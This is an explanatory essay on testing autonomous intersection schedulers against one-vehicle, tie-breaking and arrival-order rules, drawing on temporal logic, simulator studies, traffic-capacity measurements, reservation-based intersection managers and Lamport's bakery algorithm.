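# Checking an autonomous intersection scheduler: one vehicle at a time, right-of-way on ties, and first-come-first-served order

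## What an intersection scheduler does and the three rules it is tested against

An intersection scheduler is a program that decides the order in which vehicles may enter a road junction. Consider an all-way stop, where every approach has a stop sign and no sign or light gives one road priority over another. If four cars arrive within a few seconds of each other, one on each road, human drivers settle the order from what they remember of who came first, and with a wave of the hand if nobody is sure. Self-driving cars need some other way to settle it, and one option is to leave the decision to a single scheduler with data on all four cars.

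Driving simulators already contain schedulers. LGSVL, an open platform for running self-driving software in a simulated city, has a central one. Li and Wang (2023) tested it in *Simulation-based Validation for Autonomous Driving Systems* and found that vehicles at an all-way stop rely on the scheduler to tell them when to go, rather than deciding from their own surroundings. The scheduler uses the map and every vehicle's position and speed, tracks the order in which vehicles reach their stop signs, and lets them in in that order. CARLA, another open simulator, handles junctions without traffic lights similarly. *Formalizing traffic rules for uncontrolled intersections*, by Karimi and Duggirala, describes how CARLA's built-in driver takes vehicles through one at a time, first in, first out.

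A scheduler could also run at a real junction and exchange messages with the vehicles. In *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, Dresner and Stone (2008) proposed an "intersection manager", a computer at each junction that grants or refuses requests from approaching vehicles to reserve a passage. It could also imitate a stop sign or a traffic light. Scheduling is harder at a real junction than in a simulation, because a simulator stores the exact position of every car, while a roadside computer depends on what the vehicles transmit. Dresner and Stone therefore require that lost or corrupted messages never cause a collision, though they may delay a vehicle.

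Li and Wang object on principle to LGSVL's central scheduler because the simulator's purpose is to test vehicles that decide for themselves. The objection seems fair. Using a central scheduler limits what a good result could show about cars that meet at a stop sign without one.

### The three rules and where they come from

Li and Wang checked the scheduler against three rules for an all-way stop, which they label p1, p2 and p3:

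- At most one vehicle is in the junction at any time (p1, here the one-vehicle rule).
- When two vehicles arrive together, the one on the right goes first (p2, the tie rule).
- The vehicle that arrived first at its entrance goes first (p3, the arrival-order rule). The entrance is the point where a vehicle passes from its road into the junction, and here the stop sign stands exactly there.

The arrival-order rule and the tie rule are ordinary traffic rules. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *California Driver's Handbook* gives the first as "The vehicle that arrives to the intersection first has the right-of-way." In a tie, drivers must "give the right-of-way to the vehicle, pedestrian, or bicyclist on your right". Both rules are written for intersections without signs but also apply at four-way stops, once drivers have stopped. They appear in the chapter *Laws and Rules of the Road*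 (2020), last changed in June 2025. Manitoba Public Insurance's *Driver's Handbook* has the same two rules for four-way stops, except that the first vehicle to *stop* goes first.

California's statute covers less than its handbook. *Vehicle Code section 21800*, as published by Public.Law, requires a driver to yield to any vehicle that has already entered the intersection from a different highway. If two vehicles enter an all-way stop at the same time, the driver on the left must yield to the vehicle on their immediate right. The section has no rule about order of arrival.

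It also has no one-vehicle rule, and neither does the handbook. The closest thing was a sentence in an older edition, which told drivers to yield to traffic "already in the intersection or just entering the intersection". Karimi and Duggirala translated that edition into formal logic, and in their reading a car has to stop only if its path overlaps with that of the vehicle inside. *Specification and Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Bozga and Sifakis, 2021), which takes its all-way-stop rules from Wikipedia, allows two cars that arrive opposite each other to cross at the same time if both go straight and nobody is on their right. So the one-vehicle rule forbids things that drivers may lawfully do.

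The rule that only one vehicle may be in the intersection at a time resembles an old problem in computing. In 1965 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra considered several programs that run side by side, each with a "critical section" of code that it must not execute while another program is in its own. He showed in *Solution of a Problem in Concurrent Programming Control* how to ensure that "one and only one" of them is in its critical section at any moment. Computer scientists call this requirement mutual exclusion, and the term now covers any resource that two users must never hold at once, such as a printer or a file. At a stop sign, the vehicles correspond to the programs and the intersection is the resource. The traffic rule requires only "at most one" vehicle, since the intersection can be empty.

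### Safety and liveness

A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens. The one-vehicle rule is a safety property because it forbids a second vehicle in the junction. Any violation occurs at a definite moment, and a recording up to that moment is enough to prove it, whatever the vehicles do afterwards. The arrival-order rule, at least as stated in plain words, is also a safety property because it forbids a later arrival from entering ahead of an earlier one.

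A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. At an intersection, one such property is that every vehicle waiting at an entrance eventually enters. No finite recording can show a violation of this property, because a vehicle that has waited for ten minutes may still enter in the eleventh.

A scheduler must let vehicles through as well as prevent collisions. If it held every vehicle at its stop sign forever, it would obey the one-vehicle rule, but no vehicle would cross. Dresner and Stone therefore ask that vehicles following the protocol should never collide and that every vehicle should eventually cross, even when the others would be better off if it were left stranded. The worst failure of the second requirement is a deadlock, in which every vehicle waits for another and none can move.

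Testers avoid the problem with liveness by setting a deadline. Li and Wang assume that every property they check is either a safety property or a requirement that some desirable condition occur within a given number of steps. A recording can show a violation of "every waiting vehicle enters within 60 seconds", so the deadline makes this requirement, strictly speaking, a safety property. The drawback is that somebody has to choose the 60 seconds.

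### Runs and the map

To check the three rules, a tester needs a record of what the vehicles did. Li and Wang use a *run*, a list of states that the simulator produces at regular intervals. Each state gives every vehicle's position, speed, waiting time and itinerary (the route still ahead). The waiting time is the time since the vehicle's speed last became zero, so of two cars at their stop signs, the one with the longer waiting time arrived first. Equal waiting times mean a tie.

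"Arrived" therefore means "came to a halt", as in Manitoba's wording. But Manitoba also tells drivers to roll slowly forward after stopping, to show they intend to go. If a simulated car did this and then stopped again, its waiting time would restart and it would lose its place in the queue.

In Bozga and Sifakis's model, a vehicle keeps a constant speed during each interval between states and advances along its route by that speed times the length of the interval. The stretch it has covered is removed from the front of its itinerary, and its controller then sets a new speed. At 6 metres per second and two states per second, a car moves 3 metres between states. The states don't record what happens between them, so two cars could share the junction for a fraction of an interval without any state showing it.

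LGSVL exports a car's coordinates in space, but these alone are not enough to tell which lane the car is in or how far it is from the stop sign. Li and Wang therefore convert the simulator's map into a graph, a set of points joined by one-way lines. Each line is a piece of lane with a length, and a position is a distance along it, such as "5 metres from the start of lane 1". The distance from one position to another is the length of the shortest drivable route, or infinity if there is no route. Because lanes run one way, the distance there and the distance back can differ. A road is a chain of lanes without branches, and the junctions are the remaining parts of the graph between roads. A program can therefore check whether a vehicle is in a junction by looking up which line it is on.

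Li and Wang's graph covers only single-lane roads and reduces each lane to its centre line, so a car is a point with no length or width. The graph therefore cannot show whether a car's bumper sticks out past the stop sign.

### Four words for time

Two of the three rules concern what happens before what, and a single state cannot show that. Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with operators for statements about a whole run. The rules need "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". All four can be tried out on a run of five states, one second apart, in which car A stopped two seconds before car B:

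| State | Car A | Car B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | at its entrance, waiting 2 s | at its entrance, waiting 0 s |
| 1 | at its entrance, waiting 3 s | at its entrance, waiting 1 s |
| 2 | in the junction | at its entrance, waiting 2 s |
| 3 | in the junction | at its entrance, waiting 3 s |
| 4 | beyond the junction | in the junction |

"Always" (written □) means in the current state and every later one. From state 0, "A and B are not both in the junction" always holds, but "B is at its entrance" does not, because it is false in state 4.

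A condition holds "eventually" (◇) if it is true in the current state or at least one later state. B is eventually in the junction because it is there in state 4. If the recording had stopped at state 3, it would show no state with B in the junction, though B might have entered a second later.

"Next" (N) means one state later. "Next, A is in the junction" is false at state 0 and true at state 1. State 4 has no next state. Bozga and Sifakis define the operators for runs that never end, so anyone who applies them to a recording has to decide how to evaluate them at its last state.

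"P until Q" (P U Q) is true if Q holds now or in some later state, and P holds in every state from now up to that one. From state 0, "B is at its entrance until A is in the junction" is true because A is in the junction at state 2 and B is at its entrance in states 0 and 1. "A is at its entrance until B is in the junction" is false because A has left its entrance by state 2 and B doesn't enter the junction until state 4.

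The logic defines "until" more strictly than everyday English does. "P until Q" is true only if Q eventually happens, and if Q holds straight away, P need not hold at all. If A broke down at the stop sign and never moved, "B is at its entrance until A is in the junction" would be false, even if B waited for ever. An ordering rule that uses this operator therefore includes a liveness requirement that its plain-English version does not have.

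The formal version of each rule begins with "always", followed by an if-then statement. That statement is checked from every state of the run, so a violation counts whenever it occurs.

### Why test on simulated traffic

A simulation covers only the runs that somebody produced, not every possible run as a proof would. Li and Wang still use simulation because they think that formal proof works only for components and that whole driving systems are too complex to prove formally. Such a system consists of many vehicles, each with partial knowledge of its changing surroundings. Bozga and Sifakis add that it contains AI components whose behaviour nobody can explain. A scheduler alone is a small component, but whether a car that it holds back stops at the line depends on the car's speed control, brakes and remaining distance. A car that overshoots breaks the one-vehicle rule, just as a bad decision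 by the scheduler does.

Simulation is also limited because most simulated driving is uneventful. Companies report huge numbers of simulated miles as evidence of safety, but Li and Wang reject this argument because some miles test far more than others. Bozga and Sifakis hold that even billions of simulated miles without an accident prove nothing about safety unless someone can explain how simulated miles relate to real ones. Accidents are also a crude measure. Karimi and Duggirala prefer to count every traffic rule violation, since a car can go out of turn many times before it hits anything.

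Random traffic would rarely test the tie rule. Suppose that four cars each stop at a random moment within the same minute, and that the simulator records ten states per second, or 600 in the minute. A given pair of cars would then tie about once in 600 such meetings, and all four would tie about once in 216 million. Li and Wang instead started four simulated cars at equal distances from the junction and at equal speeds, so that all four reached their entrances together.

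## Stating that only one vehicle may be in the junction

Li and Wang write the one-vehicle rule for a junction j as follows:

∀a. ∀a′. □[(a@j ∧ a ≠ a′) → ¬ a′@j]

The letters a and a′ stand for vehicles, and ∀ means "for every", so the rule covers every pair of vehicles in the simulation. The box □ means "always", and "a@j" means that vehicle a is in the junction. The signs ∧, → and ¬ mean "and", "if … then" and "not". The rule is that in every state, if a is in the junction and a′ is a different vehicle, then a′ is not in the junction.

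The condition a ≠ a′ keeps the formula from applying to a vehicle paired with itself. Without it, any vehicle that entered the junction would break the rule. Four vehicles make six pairs, and a single state with both members of any pair in the junction breaks the rule. The formula contains no "until" or "eventually", so a tester doesn't need to decide how to treat the last state of a recording.

The hard part is defining "@j", because whether a vehicle is in the junction depends on where the junction begins and which part of the vehicle counts.

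### Where the junction begins

Traffic rules are little help in locating the junction's boundary. The edition of the California handbook that Karimi and Duggirala used defines an intersection as "any place where one line of roadway meets another roadway", without specifying where its edge is.

Li and Wang's map does give the junction a boundary. In their definition of @, a vehicle is in the junction if it is on one of the junction's pieces of lane, at a distance η from the start of that piece, where η ranges from zero to the full length, inclusive. A car standing exactly on the entrance point has η = 0, so it is in the junction. The theory behind the map leads to the same result. In Bozga and Sifakis's graphs, distance zero along a line is the point where the line starts, and the approach road ends at that point, so the entrance belongs to both the road and the junction.

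The stop signs are exactly at the entrances, so a car that has stopped correctly is already in the junction by this definition. If cars A and B are waiting at two different entrances, A@j and B@j are both true, and p1 fails before the scheduler has let either car go. It also fails whenever one car crosses while another waits, which is normal at a busy stop sign. Worse, the tie rule and the arrival-order rule apply only when two vehicles are at their entrances at the same time, so no run that tests either rule can pass p1.

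Li and Wang's monitor can't have worked this way. In a few of their runs, all four cars reached their stop signs together, and p1 still passed. Either the software excluded the entrance point from the junction or the cars stopped slightly short of it.

The smallest repair is to count a vehicle as inside only once it is past the entrance. In the formula, "a@j ∧ ¬ a@j.en" replaces "a@j", where j.en is the entrance, with the same change for a′. The exit needs no similar change, because a departing car is on the exact exit point for at most one state unless it stops there.

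Even in the repaired version, a few centimetres can decide whether a car that stops near the line counts as being in the junction. A tester could start the junction half a metre further in, but would then miss a car that creeps 40 centimetres over the line. The tester could instead move the stop signs back a metre or two from the entrances, but the two ordering rules would then have to refer to the stop signs rather than the entrances.

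Karimi and Duggirala avoid the problem by using events instead of positions. A vehicle has arrived when it touches a box covering the last few metres of its lane (4 in their example). It has entered when it touches a second box on the border of the intersection, and exited when it no longer touches a box on the far side. A vehicle is *at* the intersection if it has arrived but not entered, and *in* it if it has entered but not exited, so it can't be both. A vehicle that stops a metre short of the line is still *at* the intersection.

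The scheduler and the monitor must use the same junction boundary, whatever it is. LGSVL's scheduler used a smaller zone than the junction on the map, and this mismatch alone caused many of its p1 failures.

### Centre point or whole vehicle

Suppose that the point representing a car in Li and Wang's model is the car's centre, and that the car is 4.5 metres long. When the centre reaches the exit, its rear 2.25 metres are still in the junction. When the next car's centre reaches its own entrance, its front 2.25 metres are already inside. Both cars are then partly in the junction, and p1 has only just begun to apply to the second. With a 16-metre lorry, 8 metres of trailer could still be inside when the rule stopped applying to it.

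To count the whole vehicle, let x be the distance of its front bumper past the entrance, D the length of its path through the junction and L the length of the vehicle. The rear bumper is at x − L, so the vehicle is in the junction when

x > 0 and x − L < D.

The car in the example is then inside the junction while its front bumper travels 19.5 metres rather than 15. At a steady 6 metres per second, that takes 3.25 seconds instead of 2.5.

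Researchers who measure real traffic use the same definition. Al-Kaisy and Doruk (2023), in *Capacity at All-Way Stop Control Intersections*, filmed an all-way stop in Bozeman, Montana, for four days. They timed each vehicle from when its front edge crossed the stop line to when its rear edge cleared the intersection. In Karimi and Duggirala's simulator, the underlying game engine also accounts for the whole vehicle by checking whether its three-dimensional shape overlaps each box.

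Li and Wang's states would need to include each vehicle's length and a record of the road just behind it, because the rear bumper may still be on a stretch that is no longer in the itinerary. Bozga and Sifakis's framework can treat a lane as a strip with a width rather than a line, but this doesn't help, since a vehicle's position is still a single distance along the strip.

A tester who has only the vehicles' centre points can approximate the one-vehicle check by extending the junction by half a car's length at each end. This works if all the vehicles are about the same length and a car whose centre is exactly on the new boundary counts as outside.

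It is better to count a vehicle as in the junction when any part of its body is inside than to check only its centre point. Every failure the centre-point version reports is real, because a vehicle whose centre is in the junction also has part of its body there. But that version misses failures in which only a vehicle's nose or tail is inside, and those can end in a collision.

### What one at a time costs

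If each vehicle has the junction to itself for t seconds, at most 3600/t vehicles can cross in an hour, or about 1,100 when t is 3.25. But at a stop sign every car starts from rest, and with a constant acceleration of a m/s² it needs √(2d/a) seconds to cover d metres. For 19.5 metres at 2 m/s², this is 4.4 seconds, or about 815 vehicles an hour. A brisk 3 m/s² gives 3.6 seconds, or about 1,000 vehicles an hour. Both figures assume that each car starts the instant the previous one leaves the junction.

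Human drivers do better. Traffic engineers measure the *headway*, the time between one car and the next leaving the same road while a queue is waiting. The US National Academies' *Saturation Headways* has average headways from field measurements in the 1990s at all-way stops with one lane on each approach. The current *Highway Capacity Manual*, American engineers' standard reference for such calculations, uses almost the same values, which the National Academies' *Reliability and Quality of Service Evaluation Methods for Rural Highways* (2024) reproduces. A headway applies to one road only. If every road with a queue sends in one car per headway, the flow through the whole junction is the number of those roads times 3600, divided by the headway:

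| Roads with a queue | Measured headway (s) | Current manual (s) | Whole junction, vehicles per hour (from measured headway) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 3.86 | 3.9 | 933 |
| Two, opposite each other | 4.78 | 4.7 | 1,506 |
| Two, at right angles | 5.88 | 5.8 | 1,224 |
| Three | 7.37 | 7.0 | 1,465 |
| Four | 9.50 | 9.6 | 1,516 |

With queues on all four roads, a car enters every 2.4 seconds on average but takes 3.6 to 4.4 seconds to leave, by the estimate above, so drivers must be sharing the junction. Letting only one car in at a time would cut the flow by between a third and nearly a half.

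The table also shows that two queues facing each other get about 1,500 vehicles an hour through the junction, while two queues at right angles get about 1,200 through. According to the National Academies' *Theory and Models*, a chapter of the same study, drivers from opposite roads enter a busy four-way stop at roughly the same time, and the north–south and east–west roads take turns. Two opposite cars that go straight across together violate p1 from the first state in which both are inside, although Bozga and Sifakis's rules allow them to cross together.

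More recent measurements are lower. At the Bozeman site, Al-Kaisy and Doruk found an average capacity of 892 or 783 vehicles an hour, depending on how they identified busy periods, and individual periods ranged from about 400 to 1,400. These averages are no better than the estimate for one car at a time, but the site is next to a university campus, and they attribute the low figures mainly to pedestrians. A scheduler that admitted one car at a time would have to wait for the same pedestrians, so it would do worse than the estimate too. Sharing the intersection also made a difference in Bozeman. In one of their two analyses, capacity rose by about 119 vehicles an hour for each one-vehicle increase in the average number waiting on the other roads. They had expected a rise because cars from different roads can use the intersection simultaneously if their paths don't conflict.

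### Excluding only vehicles whose paths conflict

A weaker rule would let vehicles share the junction unless their paths meet:

∀a. ∀a′. □[(a@j ∧ a′@j ∧ a ≠ a′) → ¬ conflict(a, a′)]

Here "conflict(a, a′)" means that one vehicle still has to clear some part of the junction that the other will use. Two cars facing each other can each turn left, turn right or go straight, which makes nine combinations. Only in the four combinations without a left turn do the paths neither cross nor merge. The field measurements show that this distinction matters to drivers, since headways averaged 4.4 seconds for those four combinations and 5.8 seconds for the other five.

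Karimi and Duggirala built a controller on this principle for CARLA. They call each path through the intersection, from one incoming lane to one outgoing lane, an intersection lane. It has a width, and two such lanes overlap if they share any space. The game engine works out all the overlaps once, at the start. The controller then handles a car as follows:

1. On arrival, the car's turn signal tells the controller which intersection lane it requests. A left signal can request two, since it may also mean a U-turn.
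2. Once inside, the car reserves its own lane and every lane that overlaps it.
3. The car gives up an overlapping lane as soon as its body has passed through it, even if the car itself is still in the intersection.
4. A car at the entrance must wait as long as a car inside has reserved the lane it requests.

The rules on arrival order and ties still decide which car enters first, but the next car may enter right after it if its own lane is free. In one of the simulated scenes, a car from the north enters while cars from the south are crossing, because their paths don't meet. A car from the east has to wait, but only until the lane it needs is clear.

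These rules let two cars enter together if they arrive at the same moment from opposite directions and one wants to turn left across the other's path. Neither came first, neither is on the other's right and nobody is inside yet, so no rule holds either of them back. Both can enter in the same time step, before a reservation can stop either one. The same kind of error occurs in mutual exclusion when two programs both check that a resource is free and then both take it. Admitting only one car per time step would keep the two cars from entering together, and so would a rule that left-turning cars give way to oncoming ones. Li and Wang have that rule for traffic lights but not for stop signs.

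Karimi and Duggirala write that their controller increases traffic flow compared with CARLA's usual one-at-a-time driver, but they didn't measure the increase. They evaluated the controller only by watching several simulated traffic flows and judging whether they looked right. The gain is plausible given the headways above.

### Reserving small areas for short times

Dresner and Stone's intersection manager goes further and lets even cars on crossing paths share the junction, provided they are never in the same place at the same moment. It divides the junction into a grid of n by n square tiles. In Dresner and Stone's system, a car gets a passage in these steps:

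1. The car sends a request with its expected arrival time and speed, its size, how hard it can accelerate and brake, and which way it wants to turn.
2. The manager simulates the crossing in small time steps and works out which tiles the car would cover at each step, with a margin around it.
3. If another car has already reserved one of those tiles for that moment, or for just before or after it, this crossing won't work. The manager first tries a crossing in which the car accelerates as hard as it can, then one at constant speed. It doesn't allow the second kind to cars that would arrive at less than about 10 metres per second, because they would block too many tiles for too long.
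4. If a crossing works, the manager reserves the tiles and sends back a confirmation, including how the car must accelerate. Otherwise it refuses, and the car slows down and asks again.
5. No car enters without a confirmation, and each one reports when it has left.

The manager handles requests in the order they arrive. The margins in time and space allow for cars that are slightly early, late or off their path. Dresner and Stone needed these margins even in simulation, because the gaps between time steps weakened the guarantee that only one car has a tile at a time. Tiles at the edge of the junction have a longer time margin, so that a fast car doesn't come out right behind a slow one and run into it.

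Logically, this is still p1, but applied to each tile instead of to the whole junction, so no two cars may be on the same tile in the same state. With n = 1, the junction is a single tile and the rule is p1 itself. With n = 2, two opposite cars that go straight use different tiles and can cross together. As the tiles get smaller, the rule comes closer to a plain ban on collisions. More tiles do not always shorten delays. With two lanes in each direction, a 3 by 3 grid caused longer delays than a 2 by 2 grid, because opposite cars near the middle of the road both needed the middle row.

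Dresner and Stone measured delay, the extra travel time that the junction causes. Their first simulations had one lane in each direction, a speed limit of 25 metres per second, no turning and no acceleration inside the junction. With a single tile, delays stayed tiny up to about 0.65 vehicles per second (2,300 an hour), then rose sharply. A car that had slowed down for lack of a reservation had to cross at that low speed, so it blocked the junction for longer and the next car had to slow down even more. In heavy traffic this ended in deadlock. With four tiles, the average delay was still under a tenth of a second at one vehicle per second, a rate that exceeded the capacity of every simulated traffic light. Later versions removed this cause of deadlock by letting cars accelerate inside the junction.

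Even with a single tile, the intersection handled more than twice as many vehicles as the 815 to 1,000 estimated above for a stop sign, because the cars crossed at speed. Much of the capacity lost by going one at a time at a stop sign is therefore due to cars starting from rest.

The later simulations had three lanes in each direction, some turning traffic and a 24 by 24 grid. The average delay never rose much above a third of a second. Dresner and Stone also tried a stop-sign version, which used the same tiles but gave reservations only to cars that had stopped. Its average delay was about 3 seconds in light traffic and grew as traffic increased. So at an all-way stop, even very fine tiles can reduce only the wait after the stop.

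### Choosing a version

The case for p1 is that it requires little information. A monitor needs only the vehicles' positions, and a scheduler doesn't need to know where they are going. If a car signals right and then goes straight, or breaks down halfway across, there is no other vehicle in the junction for it to hit. The lost capacity may not matter, since towns mostly use all-way stops where traffic is fairly light. At 200 vehicles an hour and 4.4 seconds each, the junction would be in use about a quarter of the time.

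p1 fails runs in which every car behaved lawfully, so a tester who wants to know whether a scheduler follows the rules of the road should use the version based on conflicting paths, which fits both the guidance and what drivers do. This version requires more preparation, because four entrances with three exits each give 12 paths, or 66 pairs, and someone has to work out which pairs overlap. That calculation must include the width of the vehicles, since two centre lines can miss each other by less than a car's width. Unlike Karimi and Duggirala's controller, a monitor doesn't have to infer a car's route from its turn signal, because Li and Wang's states include the itinerary.

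Dividing the junction into tiles makes sense where a manager can dictate how fast each car crosses, as Dresner and Stone assume. The manager sends some cars past each other so closely that a car relying on its own sensors would take it for an imminent collision. Cars that decide for themselves at a stop sign could not safely pass that close to each other.

There is little reason to check only one version in testing. If both use the same boundary, every run that passes p1 also passes the path-based rule, so a monitor that checks both can sort the failures. A run that fails both had cars in the junction on conflicting paths at the same time. If a run fails only p1, the cars sharing the junction were on separate paths, which is harmless in itself but still a fault if the scheduler was designed to let in one car at a time.

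## Stating that vehicles enter in order of arrival

Li and Wang write the arrival-order rule, p3, as follows:

∀j.en. ∀j.en′. ∀a. ∀a′. □[(a@j.en ∧ a′@j.en′ ∧ a.wt < a′.wt) → ((N a@j.en) U a′@j)]

j.en and j.en′ are entrances of the junction, and a.wt is the waiting time of vehicle a. N means "next" and U means "until". Whenever vehicles a and a′ are at their entrances and a has waited less time than a′, a must stay at its entrance until a′ is in the junction.

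The vehicle that has waited longer arrived earlier, because both clocks run at the same rate. If a stopped at time s and a′ at time s′, then at time t they have waited t − s and t − s′, so a has waited less exactly when it stopped later. The difference between the two waiting times stays constant while both vehicles stand still, so every state in that period gives the same order. The formula needs no condition a ≠ a′, since no vehicle has waited less time than itself.

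The N catches cars that enter together. In the earlier five-state run, car A enters the junction in state 2. If B had entered in that same state, "B is at its entrance until A is in the junction" would still be true, because "until" places no condition on B in the state where A enters. With the N, B must still be at its entrance in that state. Two cars that enter in the same state therefore violate p3 if one of them arrived first, even if their paths never meet.

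The boundary problem that makes p1 fail too often prevents p3 from ever failing. If a car standing exactly on its entrance counts as being in the junction, a′@j is true as soon as the formula applies, which satisfies the "until" at once. The repair given for p1, which leaves the entrance point out of the junction, also fixes p3.

Karimi and Duggirala state the rule without "until". When two vehicles are at the intersection, the one that arrived later must yield as long as the earlier one has not entered. A vehicle violates the rule if it must yield at one time step and has entered by the next. This forbids the same queue-jumping as p3 but omits the liveness requirement that "until" adds, so a car that breaks down at the line violates only p3. Neither version makes an exception for a car that gives up its turn, so a scheduler that sent the next car around a broken-down one would fail both.

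### When a vehicle has arrived

Both versions depend on what "arrived" means. In Li and Wang, a vehicle arrives when it halts, while in Karimi and Duggirala, it arrives when it first touches the 4-metre arrival box.

The order in which cars reach their boxes can differ from the order in which they halt, even when both drivers behave perfectly. Suppose car A brakes at a steady 2 m/s² and stops at the line, covering the last 4 metres in 2 seconds. Car B brakes at 4 m/s² and covers the same distance in 1.4 seconds. If B reaches its box 0.3 seconds after A reaches its own, A arrived first by the box, but B halts 0.3 seconds before A. Measuring arrival by the halt therefore favours late, hard braking. Traffic law doesn't settle which measure to use, since the California and Manitoba handbooks differ on this point.

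A car that creeps forward causes a worse problem. Suppose A stops at 0 seconds and B at 3 seconds. When B stops, A has waited 3 seconds and B none, so p3 requires B to stay until A is in the intersection. A then rolls forward half a metre and stops again at 5 seconds. At 6 seconds, A's waiting time is 1 second and B's is 3, so p3 requires A to stay until B is in the intersection. The "always" at the front of the formula keeps both requirements in force, so if both of A's stopping places count as being at the entrance, the run fails whichever car goes first. With the arrival box, creeping has no effect, because the monitor stores the time the car first touches the box and keeps it until the car has left the intersection.

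The clock should start when a car first halts at the entrance and keep running, despite any small movements, until the car enters. If the clock never reset when a car moved, it would also count time spent further back in the queue. A car that stopped second in line, waited there for 20 seconds, and then moved up to the entrance would go ahead of a car that had stood at the front on another road for 10 seconds.

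The arrival box handles queues correctly only if it is too short to reach the second vehicle. With a 4-metre box, a 4.5-metre car stopped at the line keeps the next car outside. But if a 2-metre motorcycle is first, a car that stops 1.5 metres behind it touches the box and gets an arrival time while still second in the queue. Karimi and Duggirala's simulated traffic included motorcycles. They don't specify the box's length, and a 10-metre box would reach the second vehicle in nearly every queue.

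A car that rolls through without stopping never reaches zero speed, so Li and Wang's definition gives it no clear waiting time. If the monitor treats that time as zero, p3 applies to the car only in a state that shows it at its entrance. At 3 metres per second and ten states per second, the car moves 30 centimetres between states, so there could easily be no state that shows it exactly at the entrance. It could then enter before a car that had been waiting for ten seconds, and p3 would still hold. The arrival box catches this case, because the rolling car touched its box later than the waiting car but entered first. But if the rolling car had touched its box first, it would have the right of way despite ignoring the stop sign. Karimi and Duggirala wrote their rules for intersections without signs, where nobody has to stop. At an all-way stop, a tester needs a separate rule that every vehicle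 must halt, because none of p1, p2 and p3 requires it.

### Taking a number

Computer scientists met the question of who came first soon after Dijkstra posed the mutual exclusion problem. His solution didn't serve programs in the order in which they asked. In 1974 Leslie Lamport published one that does, the bakery algorithm, named after shops where customers take a number at the door. A process (a running program) that wants to enter its critical section does the following:

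1. It raises a flag to show that it is choosing a number.
2. It reads the numbers of all the other processes, takes one more than the largest, and lowers the flag.
3. It goes through the other processes one by one. For each, it waits until that process isn't choosing, and then until that process has either no number or a higher one. If two have the same number, the one with the lower name goes first.
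4. It enters its critical section, and gives up its number on leaving.

Lamport uses the term "doorway" for the choosing stage, while the flag is up. If one process leaves the doorway before another enters it, the later process reads the earlier one's number and must take a higher one, so the earlier process goes first. If they are in the doorway together, either may go first. A process completes the doorway in a fixed number of steps, without waiting. If it could get stuck before it had a number, "first come, first served" would mean little.

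At a junction, taking a number corresponds to the event that fixes a vehicle's place in the order, whether that is halting, touching the box or being entered in the scheduler's list. A human driver who stops and notes which cars are already standing does something similar. The last 4 metres of braking resemble the doorway. If A halts before B touches its box, A is first by both definitions of arrival. The two definitions can give different orders only for cars that were braking over those last metres at the same time. A tester can therefore record when each vehicle touches its box and when it first halts at the entrance, and fail a scheduler only when it reverses an order that is the same by both times. The remaining pairs are close calls that human drivers might not agree on either.

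A process in Lamport's algorithm also keeps its number until it has finished the critical section, but a creeping car whose clock restarts in effect loses its number.

### First request, first served

Reservation systems, in which approaching cars request passage from an intersection manager, usually have a policy called first come, first served. According to *LIDSA* (2026), a recent design for a junction without signals, this policy has been the basis of many later systems. The name is misleading, because the manager handles *requests* in the order they come in and keeps no record of the ones it refuses. A refused car has to send a new request, which gets no priority for the earlier one.

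Suppose a car waiting at the line on a side road requests to cross immediately, which would take it 4 seconds from rest. The manager rejects the request because a main-road car has reserved part of the same space, starting in 2 seconds. Half a second later, another main-road car, still 60 metres away, requests the time just after that reservation and gets it. When the side-road car tries again, another reservation blocks it. As long as main-road cars keep reserving passages less than 4 seconds apart, the side-road car keeps waiting, even though the manager handles requests in the order they arrive. Computer scientists use the term starvation for cases like this, where one user waits indefinitely while others are served.

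*Enforcing Liveness in Autonomous Traffic Management* (Au, Shahidi and Stone, 2011) describes the problem for a main street that crosses an alley and proposes a "batch policy" to fix it. The manager collects requests in batches instead of answering each one at once. Every half-second, it takes the waiting requests for the next 3 seconds or so and sorts them by a cost, which in the paper's experiments is the square of the time the vehicle has been waiting. It then grants reservations in that order, starting with the vehicle that has waited longest.

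Sorting alone doesn't guarantee that a vehicle gets through, because reservations from earlier batches may occupy the space it needs every time it sends a request. Au and his co-authors add a lock to prevent this. Once a vehicle's cost exceeds 700, which happens after about 26.5 seconds, the manager grants no reservations to vehicles whose paths cross that vehicle's path until it has a reservation. They prove that with the lock every vehicle eventually gets a reservation, provided that it sends a new request after each refusal. This is a liveness property and doesn't guarantee arrival order, since a later car can still go before one that has waited for 10 seconds.

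Their simulations had three lanes on each road. Each lane carried 360, 540 or 720 vehicles per hour on the side road and from 72 to 2,200 on the main road. Each setting ran 100 times, for one simulated hour each time. With first-come-first-served requests, traffic on a busy main road was delayed because only the front car in each lane could ask for a reservation, so a single car from the side road could hold up several on the main road. With 540 vehicles per hour in each side-road lane and heavy traffic on the main road, the batch policy cut the average delay by a factor of about 3.6, while delays on the side road rose slightly. At 720, it could no longer keep main-road delays below 10 seconds in the heaviest traffic. When all roads were equally busy, the two policies performed about the same.

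These results show that considering waiting time helps in lopsided traffic, but they don't measure starvation of side-road cars, the problem that motivated the work. Au and colleagues expect longer delays on the side road if cars further back are also allowed to request reservations. The argument that starvation can happen doesn't depend on the experiment, since nothing in the original policy prevents it.

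In *Safe and Robust Cooperative Algorithm for Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, a dissertation that surveys such systems, Khayatian (2021) takes the opposite view, that no vehicle waits improperly long under first come, first served. This is true for a scheduler that remembers the arrival order and lets vehicles *enter* in that order, but not for one that handles each request afresh. The survey also describes a simple compromise by Aoki and Rajkumar, who serve vehicles in order but interrupt the normal sequence for any vehicle that has waited longer than a set limit.

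### What arrival order gives drivers

Entry in order of arrival limits how long a car can wait at its line. When a car reaches its line at a four-way stop, at most three others can be waiting at the other entrances, and one more may be in the junction. At 4.4 seconds per car, the estimate used above for one-at-a-time crossing, it waits less than 18 seconds if no car breaks down, not counting time spent further back in the queue. A scheduler that simply maximises the number of cars per hour does not guarantee such a limit. *A Tightly Coupled Bi-Level Coordination Framework for CAVs at Road Intersections* (2023) warns that under such a scheduler the first car on some roads may not get a turn for a long time.

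The rule also makes the order of entry easy to predict. A car can compute its turn from which vehicles were already there when it stopped, without information about where any vehicle is going or how the scheduler trades off delays. A passenger can check the order by watching the vehicles enter.

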